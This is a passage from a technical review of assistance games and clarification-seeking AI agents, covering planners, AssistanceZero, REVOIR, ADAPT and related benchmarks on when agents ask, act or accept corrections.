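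The shortcut works well when information arrives without being requested, as it does from a joystick. In one task, people used the arm to pick up a bite of food with a fork. An earlier method gave no help until it could predict with confidence which bite the person wanted, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and it helped only 31% of the time. With hindsight optimisation, the arm turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites at once. People finished sooner and used the joystick less. They also preferred this method for feeding, though not for a simpler task of grasping objects. The method can usefully prepare for several goals, but it never acts to gather information.

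### Solving for every belief

An exact POMDP solver works backwards from the last step, as in the pie problem, but does so for every belief at once. This is possible because a fixed plan has a definite value for each θ, and its value under any belief is the average of those values, weighted by probability. Three plans for the robot with the empty crust look like this:

| Plan | If Alice wants apple | If blueberry | If cherry |
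|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with apples | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask about the filling, then fill | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask about house paint, then fill with apples | 8.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Filling with apples is better than asking about the filling only if the probability that the person wants apple is above 0.95. The third plan is worse than the first in every column, so it can't be the best choice under any belief, and the solver deletes it.

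The standard method, *value iteration*, starts with one-step plans. To build longer ones, it takes each possible first action and attaches an existing plan to each observation that might follow. It calculates a row of values for each new plan, deletes the plans that are never best, and repeats until the plans are long enough. Even with these deletions, the number of candidates grows fast. With five actions, three observations and 50 surviving plans, the next round produces 5 × 50³ = 625,000 candidates.

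Assistance games add another difficulty, because the solver also has to work out what the person will do. In the version with an imaginary coordinator, it searches over every rule that Alice might follow. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this search. When the solver evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to each of Alice's actions. Alice knows θ, so the solver can find her best action for each θ separately:

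α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α′(s′, θ)

Here α is the value of the robot's plan, and α′ is the value of the part that follows if Alice does aᴴ. With three actions and ten values of θ, this takes 30 calculations for each state instead of a search through 59,049 rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal.

A designer can also replace the maximum with an average over Alice's possible actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The model then no longer assumes that she acts perfectly. But it still assumes that she has some idea of what the robot will do next, because the weights depend on how good each action is for her given the robot's plan.

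Malik and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, theirs took five seconds and the standard method hadn't finished after two hours.

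The human in this game can't name the recipe, so in the optimal solutions she signals which one she wants. In one solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because both of the sandwich's ingredients also go into the soup. Simulated humans who gave such signals got the right dish more than 90% of the time. Those who chose their actions as if they were cooking alone succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if they also made mistakes.

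*Point-based* solvers save more work by planning only for a sample of the beliefs that the robot could reach. They keep only the best plan for each sampled belief, so there are never more plans than beliefs in the sample. They enlarge the sample by simulating what might happen next, and the possible error shrinks as the sample gets denser. Malik and colleagues' update works with these solvers too. Both exact and point-based solvers plan ahead for answers, since every plan they consider includes a response to each possible observation.

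### Searching from the present

Tree search considers only situations that could follow from the robot's current one. A widely used version, POMCP, runs thousands of short simulations. Each simulation draws a value of θ, such as cherry, from the belief and treats it as the truth. The program picks an action for the robot, favouring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It then uses the response model to generate what Alice does next. When it reaches a situation not yet in the tree, it continues with random actions and uses the resulting reward to update the averages for the actions that led there. After the last simulation, the robot takes the action with the best average, observes what happens and searches again.

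This procedure gives questions their proper value without a separate formula. If the robot asks about the filling in a simulation where θ is cherry, the simulated Alice says "cherry". The program then continues in the branch for that answer, where cherry pies did well in earlier simulations, so the average for asking rises. But the simulations have to run until the pie is finished, because if they stop too early, they include the penalty for asking and miss the benefit.

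Malik and colleagues added their update to POMCP and used it on cooking games with up to about 10¹⁰ states. With four ingredients and four recipes, 30,000 simulations gave an average score of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. But searching further ahead isn't always worth the extra computation. When Fern and colleagues added search to their myopic assistants, performance improved only slightly and computation rose considerably.

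### Learning a policy by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a program practises a task many times and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. The heavy computation happens during training, so the trained program can respond at once. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together, one as the assistant and one as a stand-in for the person. In each round, they told only the stand-in which of two kinds of object to collect on a small grid. Both networks had memory, and each learned to predict the total future reward of every move. The networks received the same reward, but neither saw it until the round was over, so the assistant could find out what to collect only by watching the stand-in.

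In one experiment, every move by the stand-in reduced the pair's score by 0.4 points. The pair still scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the stand-in alone and 4.0 when the assistant also knew the goal. The assistant did nearly all the collecting, and it could learn the goal from the stand-in's first move or from the stand-in staying still. In another experiment, each could see only the neighbouring squares. The assistant followed the stand-in until a move revealed the goal, then left to collect objects by itself.

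A third experiment produced something close to a query. The assistant already knew the goal in half the rounds, so its partner had little reason to volunteer the information. When the assistant didn't know, it moved to where its partner could see it. The partner then approached until it saw the object, and took one more step only if they should collect it. Nobody programmed this exchange. Training credited the assistant's move into view with the reward that the answer later made possible, so the policy takes future answers into account without simulating them when in use.

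Ten people then took the stand-in's place in a version with lemons and plums. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while two trained networks playing together scored 4.6. In 12% of the games, the assistant misread the person and collected only the wrong fruit. When Woodward and colleagues left those games out, people did as well with the assistant as the stand-in had. The networks had developed some habits, such as always making the same first move, that differed between training runs, so a new human partner couldn't know them.

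### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* combines tree search with learning and applies them to a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see a transparent blueprint of the finished house. Each can move, place a block or break one, which allows more than 20,000 actions. Correct changes to the building earn a point each, and wrong ones lose a point.

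There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for a program to give each one a probability. Instead, a neural network estimates how likely each of ten block types is at each of the 1,100 locations, which takes 11,000 numbers. These numbers don't record which blocks go together. But the network recalculates all of them from everything that has happened so far, so a single brick can change its estimates for the rest of a wall.

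The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates how well the game will go from a given position. The rules of chess determine what each move does and who has won, but the assistant has no rules that specify what the person will do next or whether a block belongs in her house. Its network therefore also predicts her next action and the house's blueprint.

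In each simulation of the search, the program chooses an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, updates the building and adds both actions to the history. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible blueprints. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the reward still to come. The program adds this to the simulated rewards and uses the total to update the average scores of the earlier actions. After a batch of practice games, training adjusts the network so that its recommendations match the search's choices and its predictions match the simulated person's actions and the true blueprint.

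The network revises its estimate of the blueprint after every simulated human action, so the search can allow for what the assistant will learn later. But the assistant learns only from what the person builds and breaks, and it can't ask explicit questions. In one game, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others.

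In the first test, a program that imitated human builders worked on houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training. The baseline was PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that doesn't search.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Part of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
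| *AssistanceZero* | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* did better because it learned to predict the house the person wanted separately from learning how to help. Switching off its search after training made no difference to its results, which suggests that the network had already learned what the search could add.

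The assistant also needed a realistic partner to practise with. In ten minutes, real people working alone completed 80% of a house. Programs trained only to score well completed 99% or more, but assistants trained with them worked worst with other partners. The best program that only copied recorded players completed 41%, because its small mistakes added up. A program that combined copying with search completed 75%, and *AssistanceZero* used it to train its final assistant.

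With the improved model, a simulated person building alone needed 245 actions. The person needed 240 with an assistant that worked like autocomplete, 241 with one that was then trained to imitate an expert human assistant, and 179 with the final *AssistanceZero* assistant.

In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the *AssistanceZero* assistant and with an expert human player, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. They rated the helpfulness of the *AssistanceZero* assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the *AssistanceZero* assistant than they did alone. This is good evidence that an assistant can help with a very wide range of goals by watching, but it doesn't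 show how much asking a few questions would have added.

### Guarantees for learning together

None of these experiments guarantees good results in a new game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides the first efficient learning methods with such a guarantee, for a simpler setting. In each round, the person sees her current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The two start without a shared language and learn over many rounds. Their performance is compared with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

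Even here, if the person and the assistant each have three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are about 1.6 million pairs of policies. The proof uses the fact that an assistant with a fixed response to each human action in effect offers the person a menu of action-response pairs, from which she can pick the one that best suits her θ. A new item adds less value when the menu is already long, and efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

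These methods guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark reward, minus a shortfall whose average per round becomes negligible over many rounds. The total shortfall grows roughly as T³ᐟ⁴ over T rounds, so halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, the total grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

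No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve a huge class of problems that researchers believe are intractable. The limit applies even if a single planner chooses both policies, so better communication wouldn't remove it. But it is a worst-case limit, and many games may be much easier.

The guarantee also requires the person to follow her own algorithm, which changes her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas Alice's robot has to infer whether she is pleased. The assistant asks no explicit questions, and each round is too short for preparation to matter. It learns from past rounds, but within a round it only reacts to what the person has just done.

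### Learning when to request help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied a robot that explores difficult ground and sometimes gets stuck. It can carry on or alert a remote operator, who may mark a point for it to head towards. The robot starts with a known goal, to cover as much ground as possible, so it asks for help rather than about preferences.

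Jiang and colleagues trained the robot's network on recordings of 134 simulated missions. The network estimates the long-run value of sending an alert and of carrying on without one. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute missions each, while also checking objects it had detected. With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 square metres on average and sent 10.7 alerts. With a fixed rule that sent an alert whenever progress stalled, it explored 596 square metres and sent 17.0 alerts. Without alerts, it explored 569 square metres. People reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, but their trust in the robot didn't differ clearly between the three conditions.

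In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared this policy with a simpler method that learned to judge each alert by its immediate reward, and with a version of the policy that wasn't trained on the two extra predictions. With simulated expert operators, the full policy explored 232 square metres, the simpler method 224 and the reduced policy 220. With simulated novices, the figures were 217, 206 and 199 respectively. Considering long-run rewards was therefore not enough to cover more ground than the simpler method. The robot also needed to learn when it could manage alone and when the operator's help was likely to be useful.

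## How well do language-model agents combine asking and acting?

A planner for a cooking or building game chooses from actions and goals that its designer has described in advance. A language model can write a question about almost anything and suggest almost any action, so it could help in an ordinary kitchen without anyone listing the possibilities first. It still has to decide when to ask, and in tests language models have often asked too few questions.

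### Teaching GPT-3 to ask

In 2022, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could learn to ask by copying people. They started with vague trivia questions, each paired with several clear questions the asker might have meant. For 611 of the vague questions, people wrote a clarifying question and a reply for each possible meaning, which produced 1,771 short dialogues. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3 on these dialogues and on 12,311 clear questions with direct answers, and another copy only to answer.

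On vague questions, the model that could ask for clarification gave exactly the right answer 16.1% of the time, compared with 14% for the model that couldn't. On clear questions, the two scored 24.2% and 24.4%. One reason for the small gain is that the model failed to ask about 44.6% of the vague questions. It was trained on far more examples of answering than of asking. After retraining on equal numbers of each, it failed to ask about only 7.1% of the vague questions, but it also asked more often about clear ones. Its answers got worse on both kinds of question, probably because it had much less training in answering.

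Asking more often wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers forced the original model to ask about every vague question, its score on them rose only to 16.6%, although a good reply should have made a vague question nearly as easy as a clear one. They suspected that the replies were poor, since another copy of GPT-3 played the user. The model also had no other work to fit around its question, because it could ask at most one and the conversation ended when it gave an answer.

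### Asking while making breakfast

*ADAPT*, the simulated kitchen built by Patel and colleagues, gives an agent much more to do. It has eight tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and 16 invented users. A language model plays each user and answers the agent's questions using a list of that user's preferences. Some preferences are about ingredients, such as non-dairy milk, and others are about order, such as serving drinks before food. Some depend on what is in the kitchen. For example, one user wants coffee from the espresso machine if there is one and pour-over if not. The kitchen exists only as text, but the agent can search, pour, chop and describe new actions in its own words, so it has nearly 60,000 possible actions at any moment.

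The score is the *preference satisfaction rate*:

preferences satisfied ÷ (preferences satisfied + preferences violated)

Patel and colleagues wrote a small program for each preference to check whether the agent had followed it. If the agent was supposed to make tea and didn't, all the preferences about tea count as violated. The share of preferences violated therefore depends on both how well the agent cooks and how much it has learned about the user.

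The researchers also developed a training method, *Reflection-DPO*, based on the observation that language models are better at following preferences than at finding them out. A "student" model attempts the tasks without knowing the preferences. At each step, a "teacher" model that has read the preferences suggests what to do next. For example, if the student serves the cereal plain and the teacher would have added almonds, the researchers show the student both steps and ask it to write a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's step, such as one about toppings.

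They use this question as a training example if adding it to the conversation makes the student noticeably more likely to predict the almonds. If the question doesn't help, they use the teacher's step instead, or drop the example if the student assigns that step a very low probability. They also use the teacher's step if the student already assigned it a higher probability than its own. They then train the student to favour the chosen question or action over what it originally did, while limiting how far it drifts from the original model.

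All the agents used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. With users who had not appeared in training, they scored as follows:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct, which writes down a thought before each step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
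| Teacher, which knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

In general, agents that asked more questions satisfied more preferences, but many questions were wasted. The agent that asked before every action sometimes asked about things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Reflection-DPO typically asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences, because its training included no penalty for asking. Even the teacher missed about a third of the preferences. For example, it sometimes fetched the butter and toasted the bread but did not butter the toast.

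The training data had to include questions. A student trained only to copy the teacher's actions satisfied 16.5% of preferences, far fewer than the untrained model that never asked. The teacher knows the preferences and never needs to ask, so a student that copies it learns to act as if it knew them too.

The teacher already knows what the person wants, so it has no reason to prepare for several possible answers, and a student that copies it sees no examples of such preparation. The method also scores each question by whether it helps predict the teacher's next action, so a question whose answer matters an hour later gets little credit. It can teach an agent to mix questions with actions, but it doesn't directly teach the agent to plan for answers it expects later.

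### How REVOIR weighs a question against an action

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' September 2026 system, *REVOIR* (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), takes a different approach that needs no training. It estimates how good the result would be if it acted now and if it asked first. Modeling the conversation as a POMDP and solving it exactly would take far too much computation, so REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It uses a language model for each part of the calculation.

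One question in the experiments was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR first lists up to five things the user might mean, θ₁ to θ₅. It rates how well each one fits the conversation, from 0 to 10, and rescales the scores to add up to one. The resulting weights, w₁ to w₅, are its belief b.

It then drafts an answer, a, and scores it against each possible meaning. The expected reward for giving that answer is

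U(b) = Σ wₙ G(a, θₙ) − C(a)

where G is the score, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost to the user of reading the answer. In this experiment, the user has a word budget for each message. Messages within the budget cost nothing, and the cost rises to 1 for a message twice as long as the budget.

To evaluate a question, REVOIR imagines how a user with each meaning would reply. It updates its belief after each imagined reply, drafts a new answer and scores that. If bₙ is its belief after the reply from a user who meant θₙ, the value of asking is

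V(ask, b) = Σ wₙ V(act, bₙ) − C(question) − C(reply)

It does this for five candidate questions and keeps the best one. If the conversation ends when it gives an answer, the value of acting, V(act, b), is just U(b). If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting may also bring information:

V(act, b) = U(b) + P(correction) · Σ wₙ [U(bₙ) − C(correction)]

Here bₙ is the belief after a correction from a user who meant θₙ. REVOIR roughly estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight. It asks a question when V(ask, b) is greater than V(act, b) and acts otherwise. It repeats the calculation after each reply, so it can ask several questions in a row even though it never plans more than one question ahead.

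Suppose, with made-up numbers, that REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the 1994 film 0.4. An answer about the right film scores 1 and an answer about the wrong one scores 0. Asking a question and getting a reply takes 0.1 off the score, and a correction takes off 0.05. If the answer is final, naming Gwenn has an expected score of 0.6 and asking has one of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR should ask. If the user can correct the answer, naming Gwenn has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.98, so REVOIR should answer straight away. Most of the time the user gets what she wanted without having to reply, and otherwise she only has to say that she meant the remake.

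This is a small example of integrated planning, because the agent acts now, relying on a reply it expects later. It works because naming the wrong actor does no lasting harm, whereas a later correction can't undo a robot pouring away the soup.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on *CondAmbigQA*, a set of ambiguous factual questions. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by information gain, and with one that kept asking until its belief was concentrated enough on a single meaning. They also tested ReAct, which leaves the decision to the language model. The smallest model they used, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave these results:

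| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Score | Questions if the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Asks until fairly sure | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

In this table, REVOIR and the information-gain version have budgets of 200 words per agent message and 100 per user message. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions, and the user wrote fewer replies overall, even counting the corrections. All the other methods asked more questions. With budgets of 100 and 50 words, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the user's total replies, including corrections, rose slightly to 2.2.

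When the answer was final, REVOIR scored only 0.003 higher than ReAct with this model, while asking slightly more questions and using about six times as much input and generated text. The highest score, 0.564, came from running ReAct 20 times and choosing among the results, which used over four times as much text as REVOIR. REVOIR's main advantage is that it saves the user's time. If each question or correction subtracts 0.01 from the score, REVOIR beats every other method, with or without corrections.

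REVOIR did better with stronger models. With GPT-5.4-mini and final answers, it gave more correct answers than any version of ReAct. The information-gain method and the method that asks until fairly sure came close, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR because neither checks whether a reply would improve the answer.

The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each step when it ran as an ordinary ReAct agent. At every setting above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to try to improve their answers, without considering whether they had understood the question. Longer reasoning may therefore not help a model notice more ambiguity. But all three models are small, and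 the test was about trivia, so larger agents doing practical work may behave differently.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered with some reasoning but without asking a question, it often listed every version of the film and the actor in each. These answers scored higher than those from any method that could ask, partly because the grader didn't penalise length. Listing every version is reasonable when a reader can skim the list and pick out the right film. Like the common crust that suits every filling, the list works whichever film the reader meant. The same strategy wouldn't work for breakfast, because an agent can't usefully serve eggs cooked in every possible way.

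### Results in the kitchen

In *ADAPT*, REVOIR treats a whole breakfast plan as the action to evaluate. A language model writes the plan, predicts what the kitchen will look like afterwards and checks which of the user's possible preferences the plan would satisfy. REVOIR then simulates the answers to several questions and calculates how much the plan would improve after each. The most successful version keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil".

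REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users the benchmark calls "seen" and 56.0% for new users, with about two questions per task. The fine-tuned Reflection-DPO policy satisfied 44.1% and 42.9%, respectively, with nearly ten questions. The figure for new users is fairer because REVOIR's prompt included the "seen" users' preference lists as examples, so when it served one of those users, the prompt already contained the correct list.

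In *ADAPT*, REVOIR asks all its questions before it takes any physical action, while Reflection-DPO and the other agents that can ask may do so at any step. So a two-phase agent beat agents that mix asking and acting in this comparison.

These results show that mixing questions with actions is not enough to make an agent perform well, and that a careful two-phase agent can beat one that asks carelessly during the task. They don't show that two-phase agents are better than integrated planners, because the comparison didn't include an integrated planner. The agents that could ask mid-task had more freedom to choose when to ask, but they used it badly. They didn't calculate what an answer would be worth or prepare for different replies.

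*ADAPT* also gives an integrated planner few chances to do better. The simulated user is always available and replies at once. The score ignores time, so an agent gains nothing by making the crust while it waits for an answer. REVOIR would face a much harder test if the breakfast required frozen fruit and the user was out until six.

*ADAPT* should favour mixing questions with actions, because an agent that asks everything before it searches the kitchen may ask about an espresso machine that doesn't exist. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that their two-phase design puts REVOIR at a disadvantage for reasons like this. They are probably right, but the loss may be small here, since each question deducts only 0.0005 from a score between 0 and 1. To measure it, they would have to run the same system both with separate phases and with questions and actions mixed.

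The REVOIR paper describes fully mixing questions with physical actions as an unsolved problem for its method. REVOIR can evaluate a question because it assumes that it will carry out a complete plan after the reply and then stop. If it could ask again partway through the plan, the value of an action such as opening the freezer would include the value of any question it might ask after looking inside. The value of asking now would also depend on how easily it could ask later. REVOIR would need to look several steps ahead, using a language model to simulate the kitchen and the user at each step.

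Part of REVOIR's success in the kitchen also comes from something other than its rule for asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two ways of storing the belief, with and without the example lists. For new users, the results were:

| What REVOIR assigns probabilities to | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lists of preferences | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Each preference separately | 49.5% | 56.0% |

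All four versions asked roughly two questions and used the same rule to decide when to ask. Without examples, the version that used complete lists of preferences did no better than ReAct. A complete list is probably wrong about something, and the language model may have trouble judging how well the whole list fits a short conversation. With a separate probability for each preference, the agent can learn that someone avoids dairy without also deciding how she likes her eggs.

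The kitchen experiments didn't include an information-gain version, or a version that kept the same belief but asked no questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from asking valuable questions and how much from making better guesses. Two questions can't cover an average of 5.5 relevant preferences unless the answers are broad, so the guesses must matter a good deal. Relying on guesses is useful in practice because it saves the user effort, but it makes the results weaker evidence for planning with the value of information than the headline figures suggest.

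### Goals that grow during the conversation

REVOIR can revise its list of possible intents, but it assumes that the user's actual intent is fixed. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the user's goals change during the conversation. For example, a user may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it should contain no dairy. The agent's reward is the number of the user's current goals that it satisfies.

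Their method, *GOOD*, uses a language model to suggest new goals after each round of conversation and to remove goals that are finished or now seem unlikely. It then ranks sets of goals. One version simply asks the model which set is most likely. The other compares the sets in pairs, as in a tournament. The winner of each comparison gets two points in its favour and the loser gets two against, while ties count for less. If a set has α points in its favour and β against, its estimated probability of winning is

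α ÷ (α + β)

The agent acts on sets with a high estimate if it has made enough comparisons for the estimate to be reliable. It also identifies which goals are still uncertain and can continue the conversation to learn more about them.

Ma and colleagues tested the tournament ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct goal was among 20 candidates, the tournament always picked it, while asking the model directly worked about 60% of the time. Coming up with the correct goal was harder. When the model had to write the candidates itself, the tournament was right only a third of the time, about the same as every other method.

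*GOOD* also tests its whole method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. It compares the method with agents that had either the full conversation or a summary of it, but no separate list of goals. Language models graded the results. In each area, at least one version of the method matched or beat the comparison agents on the task, usually with slightly more computation. The differences were larger for the robot and programming than for groceries, where several different baskets could suit the same person. This is modest evidence, because the paper tests several versions of the method and counts a success if any of them does well.

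Unlike REVOIR in the kitchen, *GOOD* can switch between talking and acting at any point. But a language model makes that choice, and it is given the list of goals and doesn't calculate the value of an answer. *GOOD* most closely resembles a replanning agent. Ma and colleagues don't claim that its choices are optimal.

### What newer models do without help

Most of these methods were tested on small or older models, so it matters whether stronger models now ask sensibly on their own. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks from shopping, professional work and computer programming. A language model played each user, starting with a vague request and revealing more when the assistant asked. For example, a user who wanted a toy excavator for a child began with "I need something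 to keep him busy." The assistant could keep asking until it was ready to start, and the researchers then checked which of 15 possible tasks it thought the user meant.

On average, the models put the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. With the full shopping instructions, they scored between 81% and 88%, so they were much better at doing the task than at finding out what it was. People who took the assistant's place identified the right task 48% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that in programming, at 61%, but it averaged about 38% across the three areas, and no other model averaged more.

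GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking after one or two turns, whatever the task, and picked the right product only 13% of the time. The smallest Qwen3.5 model asked for longer, taking six to nine turns, but still picked the right product only 16% of the time. Dai and colleagues trained this model to do better, but it still performed worse than people.

All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning might have helped them interpret the replies, but the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini gives little reason to think it would have made them ask more. The test also stops before the assistant does any work, so it only measures whether an assistant can learn what someone wants before acting, as a two-phase agent does in its learning phase.

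Other tests let the agent ask after it has started. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses *ALFWorld*, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as putting a mug in a cupboard. It removes the object or the destination from half the instructions, leaving goals such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks for clarification, it receives the complete instruction and carries on. This tests whether the agent notices missing information, but doesn't require it to choose a good question.

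Gulati and colleagues, who studied the timing of answers by supplying them at fixed points, also watched what models did when they were free to ask. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
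| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The models that asked questions usually did so after doing much of the work. GPT-5.2 asked more often and more specifically than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer tasks. The models also differ in how well they do office work, so its questions may not be the reason. The tasks were so hard that even agents with complete instructions mostly failed.

Gulati and colleagues consider it too late to ask a first question about the goal 43% or 50% of the way through a task. They base this mainly on their tests with software tools. In the office tasks themselves, the timing made no clear difference.

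In programming tasks, late answers were still useful. Agents solved 86% of tasks when they learned the goal near the start, 71% when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 46% when they never learned it. Some of these tasks took only one step, so "early" and "late" meant the same thing, which makes late answers look more useful than they were. But code is also easier to rewrite than many other actions are to undo, so an assistant may be able to recover from asking late when it is programming but not when it is cooking.

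## What if the person's answers are late, mistaken or unsettled?

If a robot makes a crust at noon because it expects to hear about the filling at six, its plan depends on Alice's answer. She might not reply, she might be wrong, or she might not know yet which filling she likes. The standard response model treats these problems as random errors around a fixed preference, which a robot can deal with by asking twice. But asking twice doesn't correct the mistakes that people repeat every time they answer.

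### Missing replies and wrong corrections

Suppose a robot is looking for a saltshaker, and someone tells it to try cabinet 2. If she has misremembered, the robot wastes a trip by obeying. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAVA that chooses whether to accept the correction, reject it, inspect the cabinet or ask her to confirm, based on which option has the lowest expected cost.

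Let p be the probability that the correction is true, and m the penalty for accepting a false correction or rejecting a true one. Asking takes effort c, settles the matter with probability r, and gives the right answer with probability k when it does. Then

guess = m × min(p, 1 − p)

ask = c + (1 − r) × guess + r × (1 − k) × m

In one of the study's settings, a mistake has a cost (m) of 6 and asking has a cost (c) of 1.75. The chance of a reply (r) is 70%, and the chance that a reply is correct (k) is 90%. If the correction is as likely to be true as false, the expected cost is 3 for guessing and 3.07 for asking, so a robot that can't look for itself should guess. If r rises to 95% and k to 98%, the expected cost of asking falls to 2.01. The same formula can cover late replies by treating a reply that comes too late to use as no reply.

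Inspecting the cabinet takes one or two actions, at a cost of 1 each, so GAVA usually looks. Cheng and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, giving each starting situation one true correction and one false one. In the most successful version, GAVA also knew where objects usually are, so it could doubt an unlikely claim. The researchers fixed this design in advance and ran it on 77 further starting situations:

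| GAVA compared with a robot that | Difference in average cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| always inspects | −0.58 | −0.77 to −0.32 |
| doesn't know where objects usually are | −0.52 | −0.71 to −0.25 |
| only accepts or rejects | −0.64 | −1.28 to −0.17 |
| accepts, rejects or asks, but never inspects | −0.21 | −0.63 to 0.22 |

The last comparison doesn't settle whether inspecting adds anything to asking once both robots have information about where things usually are. Allowing for unreliable replies lowered the average cost by 0.41, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When replies were always right, GAVA did no better than a rule that inspects whenever inspecting has a lower cost than asking.

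No people took part, and the simulation always listed a cabinet's contents completely and correctly. Every method finished every task, so believing a false correction never did lasting harm. The approach suits corrections about facts, such as what a cabinet contains, because the robot can look for itself. If Alice says she no longer likes cherries, the robot can't check that by opening a cabinet.

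### People who notice only part of a choice

Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer the mug carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to her. If the robot treats every part of the demonstration as deliberate, it concludes that she doesn't mind having hot coffee near her. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot sorts the features of the task into those she taught well, those she neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the rest have almost no weight.

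The robot then shows her pairs of movements, chosen by information gain, and asks which she prefers. The pairs differ mainly in the neglected features because most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about those. It also tells her what it is unsure about and asks her to focus on that. Its model of her answers gives each feature an attention weight, which is zero for any feature she is ignoring, so the robot draws no conclusions about the laptop from an answer based only on her own safety.

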